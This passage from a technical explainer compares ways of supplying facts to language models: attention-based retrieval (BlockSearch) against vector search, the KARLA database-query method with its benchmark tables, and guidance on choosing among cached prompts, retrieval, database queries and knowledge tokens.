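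| Method | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scores multiplied as the collection grows | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Only the 256 best documents kept partway through | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Both changes | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Vector search | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for a few of these.) With the changes, attention came close to vector search but rarely beat it.

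Larger models have the same difficulty. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model not trained for this task, scored 95.0% with 500 MS MARCO documents but 16.2% with 10,000. Google has since released stronger models, which may do better.

Attention clearly beat vector search on LIMIT, a test with questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" about short biographies that each list dozens of things a person likes. One vector per biography can't record every item on such a list, but attention can match a single word. With 10,000 biographies, BlockSearch with both changes ranked a correct biography first for 13.5% of questions, compared with 2.9% for vector search. A keyword search would probably do well too, since the questions repeat words from the biographies, but Gollapudi and colleagues did not include one.

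For 10,000 MS MARCO documents, the KV cache takes about 109 GB, spread over eight GPUs, while the search vectors take 20 MB. Keeping only the 256 best documents cuts the time per question from 4.5 seconds to 0.8, but the full cache still has to be stored. Training only for retrieval lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.2% to 33.6%.

### Querying a database while writing

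*KARLA* trains a language model to query an ordinary database at the moment it needs a fact, such as where Darwin was born. The results enter the model as text.

1. A program matches "Darwin" to an entity in the database and adds the entity's short description to the prompt.

2. The model begins its answer. When it reaches the birthplace, it writes a special token that stands for this relation, followed by Darwin's name.

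3. The program pauses the model, matches the name to an entity again and looks up the fact.

4. The program inserts "United Kingdom", with a short description, into the text. The model continues from there.

5. If the database has no such fact, the program inserts a failure token instead, and the model completes the answer from its own knowledge.

The failure token gives the model an unambiguous signal that nothing matched, which softmax attention can't do. It also lets users see which parts of an answer came from the database. However, the system still answers when nothing matches, so a missing fact can lead to a guess.

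To create training data, the team had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 paragraphs from facts in YAGO, a public knowledge base with 109 million facts, and mark where each query belonged. Each of the 99 relations appeared at least 1,000 times. Training does not reward the model for predicting query results, so the model is less likely to memorize them. In a tenth of the queries, the team replaced the result with the failure token, which taught the model to continue without a result.

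The main comparison is with a model whose prompt contains all the database's facts about the entity. PopQA consists of questions about little-known entities, and FActScore checks the individual claims in longer texts. The figures are percentages.

| Qwen3 model | PopQA, facts in prompt | PopQA, KARLA | FActScore, facts in prompt | FActScore, KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54.5 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
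| 1.7B | 55.0 | 79.0 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| 4B | 56.2 | 80.9 | 56.8 | 58.9 |
| 8B | 58.7 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

*KARLA* states that the system does better on both tests, but on FActScore only the 4B model does. The large lead on PopQA is also partly due to training, because the team trained KARLA to use this database but did not train the other models to read facts from a prompt. Even so, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 78.6% on PopQA, while the 8B model without a database scored 27.3%.

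Another test assigned 400 entities the facts of other entities of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. The 4B model gave the new answer 96.1% of the time with KARLA and 87.3% with the facts in its prompt. For the best-known quarter of entities, the rates were 95.6% with KARLA and 77.8% with the prompt. KARLA largely avoids the conflict between the database and what the model learned in training, because the program writes the database's answer directly into the text.

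Most of KARLA's remaining errors in this test came from choosing the wrong relation or matching a name to the wrong entity. Matching was easier than it would be in practice because the team had replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with full Wikipedia titles. When a query has several answers, the program picks one at random, so a question about Marie Curie's field could return either physics or chemistry. The system needs more training to handle new relations and can't yet chain queries to follow links.

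### Which method suits which case?

Which of these methods you can use depends on your access to the model. Putting the facts in the prompt works with any model that accepts one, including commercial models available only through an online service. A precomputed cache requires control of the server or a provider that offers caching. KBLaM, AtlasKV, SR-KI and TokenMem require the model's weights and changes to its attention code. KARLA requires the weights for training and a program that can pause the model mid-sentence. An ordinary prompt can also describe the database to the model, but this worked much less well for the small models in the KARLA tests, reaching at most 41.7% on PopQA.

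A cached prompt suits a small collection that rarely changes. With 1,000 facts instead of 10,000, the cache in the earlier example takes 2.6 GB, and each later question needs about 0.3 trillion multiplications, compared with 1.0 trillion for retrieving five facts. After about 300 questions, this saves as many multiplications as computing the cache took. There is also no search step that could miss the right fact. Frequent edits make a cached prompt less suitable, because each one requires recomputing part of the cache.

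Deployed systems commonly use retrieval, and it is the better default for collections that are large, change often or consist of ordinary documents. It needs little memory, works with almost any model and preserves the exact wording. Its weak point is the search, especially when the question doesn't resemble the text that answers it.

Database queries make the most sense when the facts are already in a database with a fixed set of relations and the answers must be exact, as with prices or dosages. They also make it easy to replace a fact that the model learned differently in training.

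Knowledge tokens suit a narrower set of cases. They require access to the model's weights, several gigabytes of spare GPU memory and training data similar to the real facts. The facts should be short, and an approximate answer must be good enough. Under those conditions, a service that answers many brief questions could use less computation than it would with retrieval, particularly if its facts change too often for a cached prompt. If exact names or numbers matter, attention can still do the search, as in Memory Sparse Attention, and the model can then read the original text.
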